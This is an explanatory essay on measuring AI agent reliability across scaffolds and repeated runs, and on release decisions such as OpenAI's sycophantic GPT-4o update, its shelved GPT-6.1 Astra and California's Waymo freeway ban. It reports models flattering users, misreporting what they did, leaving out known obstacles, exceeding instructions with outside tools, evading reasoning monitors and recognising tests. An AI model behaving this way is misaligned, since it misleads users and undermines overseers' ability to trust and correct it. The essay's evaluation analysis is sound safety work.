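Scaffolds can make a larger difference when someone attacks the agent. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that attacks on the same model could succeed more than four times as often in one scaffold as in another. The safest model was GLM-5.2 in a scaffold called Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 in two others. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, found that the scaffold mattered more for stronger models.

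Two scaffolds with similar totals may fail on different tasks. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), two scaffolds running the same Qwen model had different results on 134 of 570 cases. Only the first succeeded on 75 of these, and only the second on the other 59. Some of these differences are probably random variation between runs, but a developer could sort the cases by type to check whether either scaffold has a consistent weakness.

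For everyday tasks, the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of scaffold. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 recent models in five scaffolds on 100 tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group. An attempt passed only if it met every criterion, and about half the criteria concerned safety. The models' averages ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, while the scaffolds' averages ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%.

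In these results, choosing by average and choosing by worst result still lead to different models. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average, 62.5%, compared with 61.9% for Claude Fable 5.2. But Fable's lowest score is 60.0%, while Astra's is 55.4%, which it got in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. Choosing Fable would lower the average by 0.6 points and raise the lowest score by 4.6, which is worthwhile for a developer who can't control the scaffold. If nobody will use Claude Code, Astra's lowest score rises to 62.4%, and there is no longer a reason to prefer Fable.

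## How repeatable agent scores are

Choosing between Astra and Fable by their lowest ShellBench scores relies on a single cell for each. But an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even when the test is unchanged. A developer therefore needs to know how much a cell's score would change if someone repeated the test.

### Running the same agent again

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, using three models and two scaffolds. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run. The standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting that should make a model always pick its most likely next word. Two attempts often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small differences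 grew into different solutions.

Most cells have far fewer than 500 tasks. If tasks change from pass to fail independently of each other, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks becomes 4.7 points on 50 tasks and 8.7 points on 15. Consistent with this, when *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tested the same trained model twice, the scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks but by about 11 points on one with 50 tasks.

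An agent's total score can also stay stable while its results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on the same test, and the agent's total score had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points out of 100. Of the 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user, the agent passed 15 every time and failed one every time. Results on the other 16 changed between runs. If each combination were treated as a cell, the lowest cell score would be zero in every run, even though the set of failed cells changed.

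### Three models in four scaffolds

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service test in which a language model plays the customer. A program then checks whether the agent left the shop's or airline's database in the correct state and gave the customer the required information. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. Each system attempted the same 15 retail tasks once. The table shows how many it solved.

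| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Total out of 60 | 40 | 34 | 35 |

GPT-4o solved four fewer tasks in ReAct than in the tool-calling scaffold, which lowered its score by 0.267. Sonnet ranks first by both average and worst result. GPT-4o leads Haiku by one task on the average but trails it by one task on the worst result.

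Zhang and colleagues then reran Sonnet in the tool-calling scaffold without changing anything. Its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because it solved two tasks it had failed before. A one-task difference between Haiku and GPT-4o is therefore almost no evidence of which is better, whether they are judged by worst result or by average.

Even the largest differences could be due to chance. GPT-4o solved six tasks only in the tool-calling scaffold and two only in ReAct. If the scaffolds were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 29% of the time. The differences between the best and worst scaffolds for the other two models were not statistically significant either. If GPT-4o's true gap is as large as the measured one, a tester would need about 56 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

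The evidence that ReAct is the weakest scaffold overall is somewhat better, since ReAct came last for all three models. Across the models, 15 results favoured the better scaffold and 5 favoured ReAct, which would be fairly unlikely by chance. But these results come from only 15 different tasks, and the best and worst scaffolds were picked for comparison after the scores were known.

### One bad run

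The lowest score across repeated runs has the same problem as the lowest score across cells. Zhang and colleagues also tested eight models on their own data-cleaning benchmark, in which a faulty service sends duplicate records, errors and changing pages. They ran each model ten times on each of five tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had nearly the same average, 0.930 and 0.924 out of 1, but GPT-5's worst run scored 0, while Haiku's scored 0.787.

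GPT-5's zero came from one run out of 50. If its true rate of zeros is 2%, another set of 50 runs would contain none about 36% of the time. Averaging the worst fifth of the runs gives 0.720 for GPT-5 and 0.799 for Haiku. This gap also depends entirely on that one run, without which GPT-5 would get about 0.80.

GPT-4o's failures are much better evidence of a weakness. On the task with duplicate records, it failed 16 of 30 runs. According to the logs, it always began by requesting page 0, although the pages are numbered from 1. In the failed runs, it kept repeating the invalid request and finally submitted an empty file.

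### Ranking systems and ranking models

A leaderboard's repeatability depends on what it ranks. Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 attempts from 22 agent benchmarks, nine of them from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by Princeton researchers. They used generalizability theory, as Gringras did for safety scores.

For ranking models on one benchmark, the reliability has the same form as Gringras's coefficient, with tasks in place of benchmarks:

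V(m) / (V(m) + V(mt)/T + V(ms)/S + V(r)/(T · S)),

where T is the number of tasks and S the number of scaffolds. V(mt) measures how much the differences between models change from task to task, and V(ms), as before, how much they change from scaffold to scaffold.

On the nine leaderboard benchmarks, this reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. It was higher for ranking fixed systems, from 0.935 to 0.994, because a good fit between model and scaffold then counts as signal. The higher figures apply to a developer choosing a system to deploy, and the lower ones to someone who moves the leaderboard's top model to a different scaffold.

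Adding tasks makes the ranking of models only slightly more reliable, because it shrinks the terms divided by T but leaves V(ms)/S unchanged. Each of the nine benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds, and Hardy and colleagues calculated that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing test with 300 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. If these figures are taken at face value, reaching 0.75 would take about 33 scaffolds, but that estimate is very rough because two scaffolds are too few to measure well how much scaffolds differ.

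Another remedy is to spread the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, which raises the projected reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. This helps an average rule but not a worst-cell rule, because pooling averages out each model's particular strengths and weaknesses, and a worst-cell rule is meant to detect those weaknesses.

### From a whole benchmark to one cell

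A reliability of 0.935 for ranking systems applies only to the whole benchmark. At that level, the variance between systems is about 14 times the error variance. A cell with a tenth of the tasks has ten times the error variance, so the ratio falls to 1.4 and the reliability to 0.59. A reliability of 0.994 would fall only to 0.94. This calculation assumes that the cell's tasks resemble the rest. If systems differ more on the cell's tasks than on others, the cell will rank them more reliably than this.

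A floor depends on the score itself, so a reliable ranking is not enough. If a cell happens to contain unusually hard tasks, every system scores lower and the order stays the same, but systems that would have passed the floor now fail it. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found a similar difference when using part of a benchmark to predict results on all of it. On eight benchmarks, the best methods predicted the agents' order with rank correlations of at least 0.90, even for scaffolds they had not seen. But the share of score variation they explained fell from 90% to 65% when the scaffold was new. This doesn't contradict Hardy and colleagues, because Ndzomga ranked complete systems and did not test whether models keep their order when the scaffold changes.

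To save money, Ndzomga recommends testing new agents only on tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents solved. This cuts the number of tasks by 44 to 70% and preserves the rankings well, since tasks that almost every agent passes or fails do little to separate them. The filter is a poor fit for a gate, though, because it removes tasks that nearly every earlier agent passed. A new agent that fails one of those tasks may have the kind of weakness the gate is meant to catch.

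Repeating each task more often helps less than it seems to. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of an average score as

(B + W/N) / M,

where M is the number of tasks, N the number of attempts at each, B the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and W the average variance of a single attempt at a task. More attempts shrink only W/N. In their simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error is 7.3 percentage points. An analyst who treated the 400 attempts as 400 different tasks would report 2.5 points. Unlimited attempts at the same 20 tasks would lower the true figure only to about 7.1.

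A tester's tasks are usually a sample of what users will ask for, so this larger error applies to most floors. If the cell contains every task the agent will ever do, such as a fixed set of nightly reports, B no longer matters and repeated attempts are enough.

Milletarì and Kundu also compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training, using about 100 tasks in each of five business settings. The trained version scored lowest in consulting, with 54.5%, and second lowest in car insurance, with 56.5%. Both scores have standard errors of about 4 points, so the data don't show which setting is the weakest. But in consulting, the trained version improved on the old one by 8.8 points, with a standard error of only 1.1. This error is smaller because both versions attempted the same tasks, so much of the variation between tasks cancels out. When a setting has few tasks, it is therefore much easier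 to check whether a candidate falls too far behind the current system than whether it meets a fixed minimum score.

### Success on every attempt

An average also doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or fails different ones at random. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this called pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. An older measure with a confusingly similar name, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. For a task with a true success rate p,

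pass^k = pᵏ and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A tester can estimate pass^k for a task by dividing the number of ways to choose k of the successful attempts by the number of ways to choose k of all the attempts. With 6 successes in 8 attempts, the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising the measured success rate of 75% to the fourth power gives 32%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

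The next table compares three invented agents that each solve 80% of tasks on average. The test has five types of task with 20 tasks each, and each type is a cell.

| Agent | Average | pass^8 | pass@8 | Lowest cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F always fails one type of task and always solves the rest | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| G has an 80% chance on every task | 80 | 17 | 100 | 80 |
| H always fails the same four tasks of each type and always solves the rest | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

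G has by far the worst pass^8, but its lowest cell score is tied for the best. F is useless for one type of task, yet its pass^8 is as good as H's. So pass^k measures whether an agent can repeat its successes, while the minimum over cells measures whether its failures are concentrated in one type of task. A developer who cares about both can calculate pass^k within each cell and require a minimum value in each.

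Which measure matters more depends partly on what happens after a failure. If a program can check the result, as in much of coding, the agent can try again until it succeeds, and pass@k is the better guide. Pass@k is less useful when trying again can't fix the mistake, as when the agent has already sent a refund to the wrong customer.

In the original test, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so the agent must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. Newer agents show a smaller gap. In *E-Bench* (2026), Kimi-K3 solved 73.8% of tasks on average and 87.6% at least once in three attempts, but only 58.8% all three times.

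### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, extended the idea beyond repeated success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests were 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times, and twelve metrics covered four aspects of its behaviour:

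- Consistency is whether repeated attempts have similar outcomes, take similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness is how much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or someone rephrases the instructions.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule, such as changing a booking without permission, and how serious the violation is.

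The metric for consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. For each task, this value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails every attempt therefore scores 1, whereas its pass^k is 0, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved much faster than overall reliability, which rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Even the newest models still had inconsistent outcomes, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Surprisingly, most models coped well with failing tools but did worse when the instructions were rephrased. Their confidence matched their average accuracy better than before, but on GAIA it was no more useful than before for telling successes from failures.

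These results come from only one scaffold per benchmark, so other scaffolds might give different profiles. They also exclude models released since mid-2026.

### A safety score kept apart

Rabanser and colleagues define overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster. Their example is an agent that is safe 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They say that any deterioration in safety should count as a hard constraint, but they don't set a minimum safety score.

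The argument is sound, but their safety score doesn't fully follow it. The score is

1 − P(violation) · E(severity | violation),

where a violation has a severity of 0.25 if it is low, 0.5 if it is medium and 1 if it is high. The product is simply the average severity over all tasks, counting tasks without a violation as zero. The agent in their example therefore gets 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks. An agent with minor violations in 8% of tasks gets 0.98, which is worse than the one that causes catastrophes.

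Taking safety out of the overall average makes a decline easier to see. If safety were one of four equally weighted parts, a fall from 1.00 to 0.99 would lower the total by only 0.0025. But the catastrophic agent would still pass a minimum of 0.98 on the separate safety score.

An average of harm could clearly separate these agents if the severity scale gave a catastrophe 1,000 times the weight of a minor violation instead of four times. The developer would then have to decide how many wrong baggage fees are as bad as one leak of private data. A separate limit on the rate of severe violations avoids that decision, and Rabanser and colleagues publish the counts by severity and by type of rule that a developer would need for it. Setting the limit for each type of task would also help. If all the catastrophes happen during refunds, and refunds are a tenth of the test, an overall rate of 1% means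 a rate of 10% for refunds.

When scores are noisy, treating any drop as a failure is too strict. If a new version is as safe as the old one, its score will still be lower nearly half the time, unless violations are so rare that the scores often tie. The developer has to allow some margin for noise or run more tests.

The τ-bench part of the study is also too small to enforce a strict limit on rare, severe violations. Its 26 tasks with five attempts each give 130 episodes per agent. Even if these were independent, an agent with a severe violation in 1% of episodes would show none 27% of the time. Some violations may also have gone unnoticed, because a language model judged whether each episode contained one. Ruling out a 1% rate would take 299 episodes without a severe violation, drawn from many more than 26 tasks.

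## Blocking a release or restricting its use: OpenAI and Waymo

When a system does well overall but badly in one area, the people responsible for it can reject it, fix and retest it, or deploy it but keep it out of that area. A worst-cell gate passes or fails a whole system, so it provides only for rejection. OpenAI has used all three options since 2025, and California used the third in November 2026 against Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company.

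### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update went through before launch.

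| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Expert testing | Long conversations between staff and the model | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
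| A/B test | Feedback from a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and had not asked its expert testers to look for it, although it had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some of the testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good scores and launched the update because users had responded well. A week later, it called this the wrong decision.

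Neither the average nor the minimum of the available scores would have stopped the launch, because no score measured sycophancy. The A/B test was a poor substitute. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, and the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well on it. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

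OpenAI usually tests minor changes to training separately and then combines them into one model. Each change in this update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Developers therefore can't rely on separate tests of each change to approve the final model.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Withdrawing the update was fairly easy because OpenAI could return users to the model they had used the week before.

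OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to stop releases. It also said it would block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B results looked good. The new policy sets no minimum scores for these behaviours.

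Relying on human judgement can also block good updates. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and it doesn't say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If testers object to most updates, giving them a veto would block most releases. It would be more practical for an objection to delay the launch until someone has tested for the suspected problem. In this case, a few hundred conversations designed to invite flattery would probably have revealed the problem, since OpenAI recognised it after two days of ordinary use.

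### A model held back for deception and overreach

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

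These two faults are worse together than apart. If an agent exceeds its instructions but reports this honestly, the user can often undo the damage, but if it hides what it did, the user may not find out. A release gate with separate minimum scores for honesty and for staying within limits would miss this, because a model could score just above both minimums and still be more dangerous than one that failed only one of them.

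Little is public about the standard that the model missed. When OpenAI released the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, it mentioned an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for obeying restrictions and for avoiding deception, including one in which the model's search tool is broken. OpenAI therefore had tests for both problems, but it does not appear to have published GPT-6.1's scores or a cutoff.

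OpenAI could have reached the same decision in several ways. It may have set a fixed minimum standard for each kind of behaviour, or a limit on how much worse a new model could be than the old one. Or it may have made an overall judgement that gave honesty and obedience more weight than better writing. The decision is therefore not evidence that OpenAI has a formal rule for blocking models based on their worst result.

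OpenAI did accept some declines in its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November with a cheaper model that OpenAI recommends for everyday work (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the safety findings that OpenAI published with them. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

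Leaving out known obstacles resembles the dishonesty that helped stop GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI may have had good reason to think the new problem was milder, but outsiders can't check this without comparable scores for GPT-6.1.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two and a half to seven weeks after it would have released GPT-6.1, depending on the planned day in October. Scrapping GPT-6.1 may have caused a shorter delay than this, because OpenAI might have released GPT-6.2 in November anyway. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), OpenAI also planned to keep using GPT-6.1's base model for later versions of GPT-6, so it did not lose all the work. But the announcement came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

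Customers still had GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, which wasn't a safe fallback in every respect. The UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Rejecting a candidate means keeping the current system, so a developer needs to know how the current system does in the same cell.

Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but objects to a company making it. A developer that sets its own floor, runs the tests and loses money when a model fails has an obvious reason to lower the floor. Its competitors may also release models that it would have held back. The objection seems strong when neither the scores nor the floors are public, because nobody outside the company could tell if it had lowered its floors. It applies less to tests run by outsiders, though those outsiders still need the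 developer to give them the model before release.

### Fixing the cell and testing again

Outside testing of GPT-6.2 Astra led to one such repair. SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent the misuse of biology, tested several variants of the model before release. In some variants, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that detect dangerous biological requests, to let testers see whether the model would refuse on its own. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. An updated variant refused every request in the test, and OpenAI released the model 11 days later.

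Every variant with the full safeguards had refused these requests from the start. A gate applied only to the complete system would have passed the early version, although one of its two safeguards was hardly working. If someone had bypassed the classifiers, the model itself would have provided little protection. When a system relies on several safeguards, it is worth testing each one with the others switched off.

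Still, a perfect score on a repeated test can be misleading. A developer who knows which requests a model failed to refuse can train it on very similar ones, and the model may then refuse the tested requests without having learned to refuse others of the same kind. Testing it on new requests would give better evidence. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz therefore argues that a model's alignment may have declined even if its score is unchanged.

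One way to reduce this problem is to monitor real use as well. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. The company had a practical reason to do so. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that tests before deployment had not revealed, but that appeared during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, changed the training and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions. It then restored access to a limited group and gave users more ways to see and control what the model was doing.

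This case combined all three responses. It also shows how a newly discovered failure can become a cell. A gate based on the old tests would have kept passing the model, but the new tests can be run on every later candidate.

### Waymo's cars and the freeway

Waymo's driverless taxis have a good average safety record. Fortune reported that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). But on 11 November, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

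Waymo produced the 82% figure itself, from more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. It means Waymo's cars were in about 18 injury crashes for every 100 that comparable human drivers would have had over that distance. Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers explained the method in a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles. They took data on Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must send to the US road safety regulator, and compared it with human crash rates for the same types of vehicle, road and location.

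That paper also divided the crashes into 11 types, such as collisions at intersections and collisions with cyclists. Waymo had significantly fewer injury crashes of several types and did not have significantly more of any type. This breakdown is better than a single average, but it covers types of crash rather than situations a car might face, so it would miss a car that enters a closed road without hitting anything.

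The 82% figure is compatible with the ban because it counts injuries, while California was responding to dangerous behaviour that had not yet injured anyone. A few cases without harm are weak evidence about how dangerous that behaviour is. If cars entered closures ten times without a crash, the chance of a crash could still be as high as 26% per entry (the 95% upper bound for ten trials with no failures).

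An overall figure can also hide a bad result on one type of road. Suppose, as an invented example, that freeways account for 5% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. Waymo's cars could have twice the human crash rate there and still have 82% fewer injury crashes overall, if they had about 92% fewer on other roads. The published figure doesn't suggest that this is true, but it can't rule it out on its own.

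Waymo's problems continued after the freeway pause. By 30 November, it had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

### Keeping a system out of its weak cell

California kept Waymo's city service, which gives most of the benefit, and removed freeway driving, where the cars had failed. This avoided a choice between the average and the worst case, whereas an all-or-nothing decision would have meant rejecting the whole service or accepting the freeway driving too. Restriction is therefore often the better choice, but only if someone can recognise in time the conditions where a system does badly and then keep it out of them.

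Freeways meet both conditions. They are on the map, so Waymo's software can identify them before the trip begins and plan a route along other roads. Construction closures are much harder to plan around because they appear at short notice, and a car may have to recognise one from cones, signs or a line of police cars, which Waymo's cars had just failed to do. A car at freeway speed also has little time to find somewhere safe to go, and there is no driver to take over.

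A narrower ban, on entering construction closures, would have changed little because the cars were already supposed to stay out of them. Banning freeways rules out a lot of driving that was probably safe, but it sets a boundary the cars can reliably keep to. It mainly removes the closures where a mistake happens at high speed. The underlying weakness remains, because city streets have construction closures too.

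The amount of recognition needed depends on how badly the system does in the cell. Let u be its failure rate there and d the share of the cell's cases that the developer recognises and diverts in time. The system then fails in a share (1 − d) · u of all the cell's cases. To keep this at or below a limit f, the developer needs

d ≥ 1 − f / u.

| Failure rate in the cell | Cases to divert for a limit of 1% | Cases to divert for a limit of 0.1% |
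|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 98% |
| 40% | 97.5% | 99.75% |

These figures depend on whoever takes over the diverted cases handling them properly, and on the missed cases being no harder than the others. The second assumption is often too optimistic, since an unusual case can be harder both to recognise and to deal with.

In the customer-support example from the first section, system A has the highest average but fails 40% of escalations. Suppose the developer adds a filter that sends 90% of escalations to human staff, along with 4% of other requests by mistake. If the four types of request are equally common, the staff receive about 255 of every 1,000 requests. A handles the other 745 and fails about 39 of them, compared with 130 failures when it handles all 1,000. The developer can then keep A instead of switching to B, if it has enough staff to handle about a quarter of the requests. Whether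 that is worth the expense depends on the expected losses.

A developer can also restrict a system by user instead of by situation. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it limited the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI was worried about what people could do with the model, which it had judged could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems. Enforcing an approved list of users is easier than filtering requests by their likely purpose, but it also shuts out legitimate users who aren't on the list.

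Neither kind of restriction would have worked well for GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI could have tried to keep the update out of conversations about personal problems, but flattery could also harm someone who asks for help with a business plan, since they may be about to leave a secure job. The model could flatter people on almost any subject, so OpenAI had no clear boundary to enforce.

GPT-6.1's dishonesty was similar, because a user can't know in advance which report will be false. Its tendency to exceed instructions would have been easier to contain. A scaffold can withhold outside tools or require the user's approval before each important action, and this works even if nobody predicts when the model will overstep. But these restrictions would have removed much of GPT-6.1's appeal, which was that it could finish long tasks without help.

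Lifting a restriction requires evidence from the cell that the system is no longer allowed to enter. Even millions of miles of city driving can't show that a car now handles freeway closures. Waymo would have to get that evidence from simulations, closed tracks or freeway trips with a human driver ready to take over. A support company can similarly let system A draft replies to escalations while staff decide what to send.

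## When a worst-cell rule is worth its cost

If nobody can keep a system out of its weak cell, the developer has to decide how much average performance to give up for a better worst result. Statisticians and philosophers have argued about this kind of choice since the 1940s, and most of their arguments also apply to AI agents.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, treats a statistical decision as a choice made without knowing the true state of the world, where the loss depends on both the decision and the state. The *minimax rule* is to choose the decision with the smallest maximum loss, which is maximin with losses in place of scores. Wald proved that such a decision exists under fairly weak conditions. His proofs use the theory of two-player games in which one player wins what the other loses, and treat the true state as if an opponent had picked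 it to do the most harm.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, objects that this rule can ignore evidence. Suppose a person owns a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new one costs 1 unit. Using the old one gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Under the minimax rule, the person buys a new ladder because a certain loss of 1 is better than a possible loss of 10. They make the same choice however many inspections the old ladder passes, unless the inspections are infallible.

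Savage's remedy is *minimax regret*, the rule from the first section that picks the choice with the smallest maximum shortfall. Replacing a sound ladder falls 2 units short of the best outcome, and using a defective one falls 9 short. Following an inspection that is right 95% of the time has an expected shortfall of 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.1 if it is sound, so a person who minimizes regret will use the inspection. By contrast, a developer who considers only the worst raw outcome could keep an old system whatever the tests of a new one show.

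Regret has problems too. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected that adding a candidate can change the winner, even if the new candidate doesn't win. Savage compares this to a banquet committee that is about to agree on chicken, hears that goose is also available, and compromises on duck. The rule can also sacrifice a lot for a small gain. In one of Savage's examples, a statistician estimates how often a coin lands heads from 100,000 tosses. If the true rate is exactly one half, the minimax estimate has an expected squared error about 0.6% smaller than the ordinary estimate. It is worse whenever the true rate is more than 4 percentage points away from one half.

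Savage defends minimax regret only as a rule of thumb, reasonable when the probabilities are vague, the maximum regret of the chosen option is small, and the alternatives could turn out far worse. In the preface to the second edition, Savage lists minimax rules among the ill-founded methods of statistics.

### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objects that maximin ignores probabilities, so anyone who always followed it could never cross a street. In his example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent job in Chicago, which they would have to fly to. The worst outcome of choosing the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin selects the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is.

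Harsanyi was responding to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* that people who did not know their place in society would judge its institutions by how the worst-off person fares. Harsanyi objects that this gives the worst-off person absolute priority. Society would have to provide a very expensive treatment that helped that person slightly, even if it could then no longer afford higher education for some of its most gifted students. Harsanyi thinks maximin gives sensible results only when maximizing expected benefit would do about as well.

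Rawls replied that maximin is for large-scale questions, not small ones such as how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi sees no reason scale should matter, since a health service faces the doctor's choice with hundreds of thousands of patients. Even if Rawls is right, his reply doesn't help a company that wants to use maximin to choose an agent for one product.

### Two agents and irreversible tasks

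Suppose a developer is choosing between two agents. Most of the tasks the agents will do are ordinary, but in 2% of them an agent could make a mistake that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a customer's records.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on ordinary tasks | 92% | 88% |
| Success on irreversible tasks | 80% | 96% |
| Ordinary failures per 1,000 tasks | 78.4 | 117.6 |
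| Irreversible failures per 1,000 tasks | 4.0 | 0.8 |

Choosing B means 39.2 more ordinary failures and 3.2 fewer irreversible ones. B therefore has the lower expected loss if an irreversible failure costs more than 39.2 / 3.2, or about 12, times as much as an ordinary one. In general, if irreversible tasks are a share q of all tasks and their failures cost k times as much, B is better when

k > (1 − q) / (4q).

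The threshold is about 250 if one task in a thousand is irreversible, and just under 5 if one in twenty is. If both kinds of failure are equally bad, B is better only when more than 20% of tasks are irreversible.

Maximin selects B in all these cases, because B's lowest score is 88 and A's is 80. If irreversible tasks are rare and failing them is only slightly worse than failing others, this is the kind of mistake Harsanyi describes. With one irreversible task in a thousand, choosing B prevents one irreversible failure in about every 6,000 tasks but causes 250 more ordinary ones.

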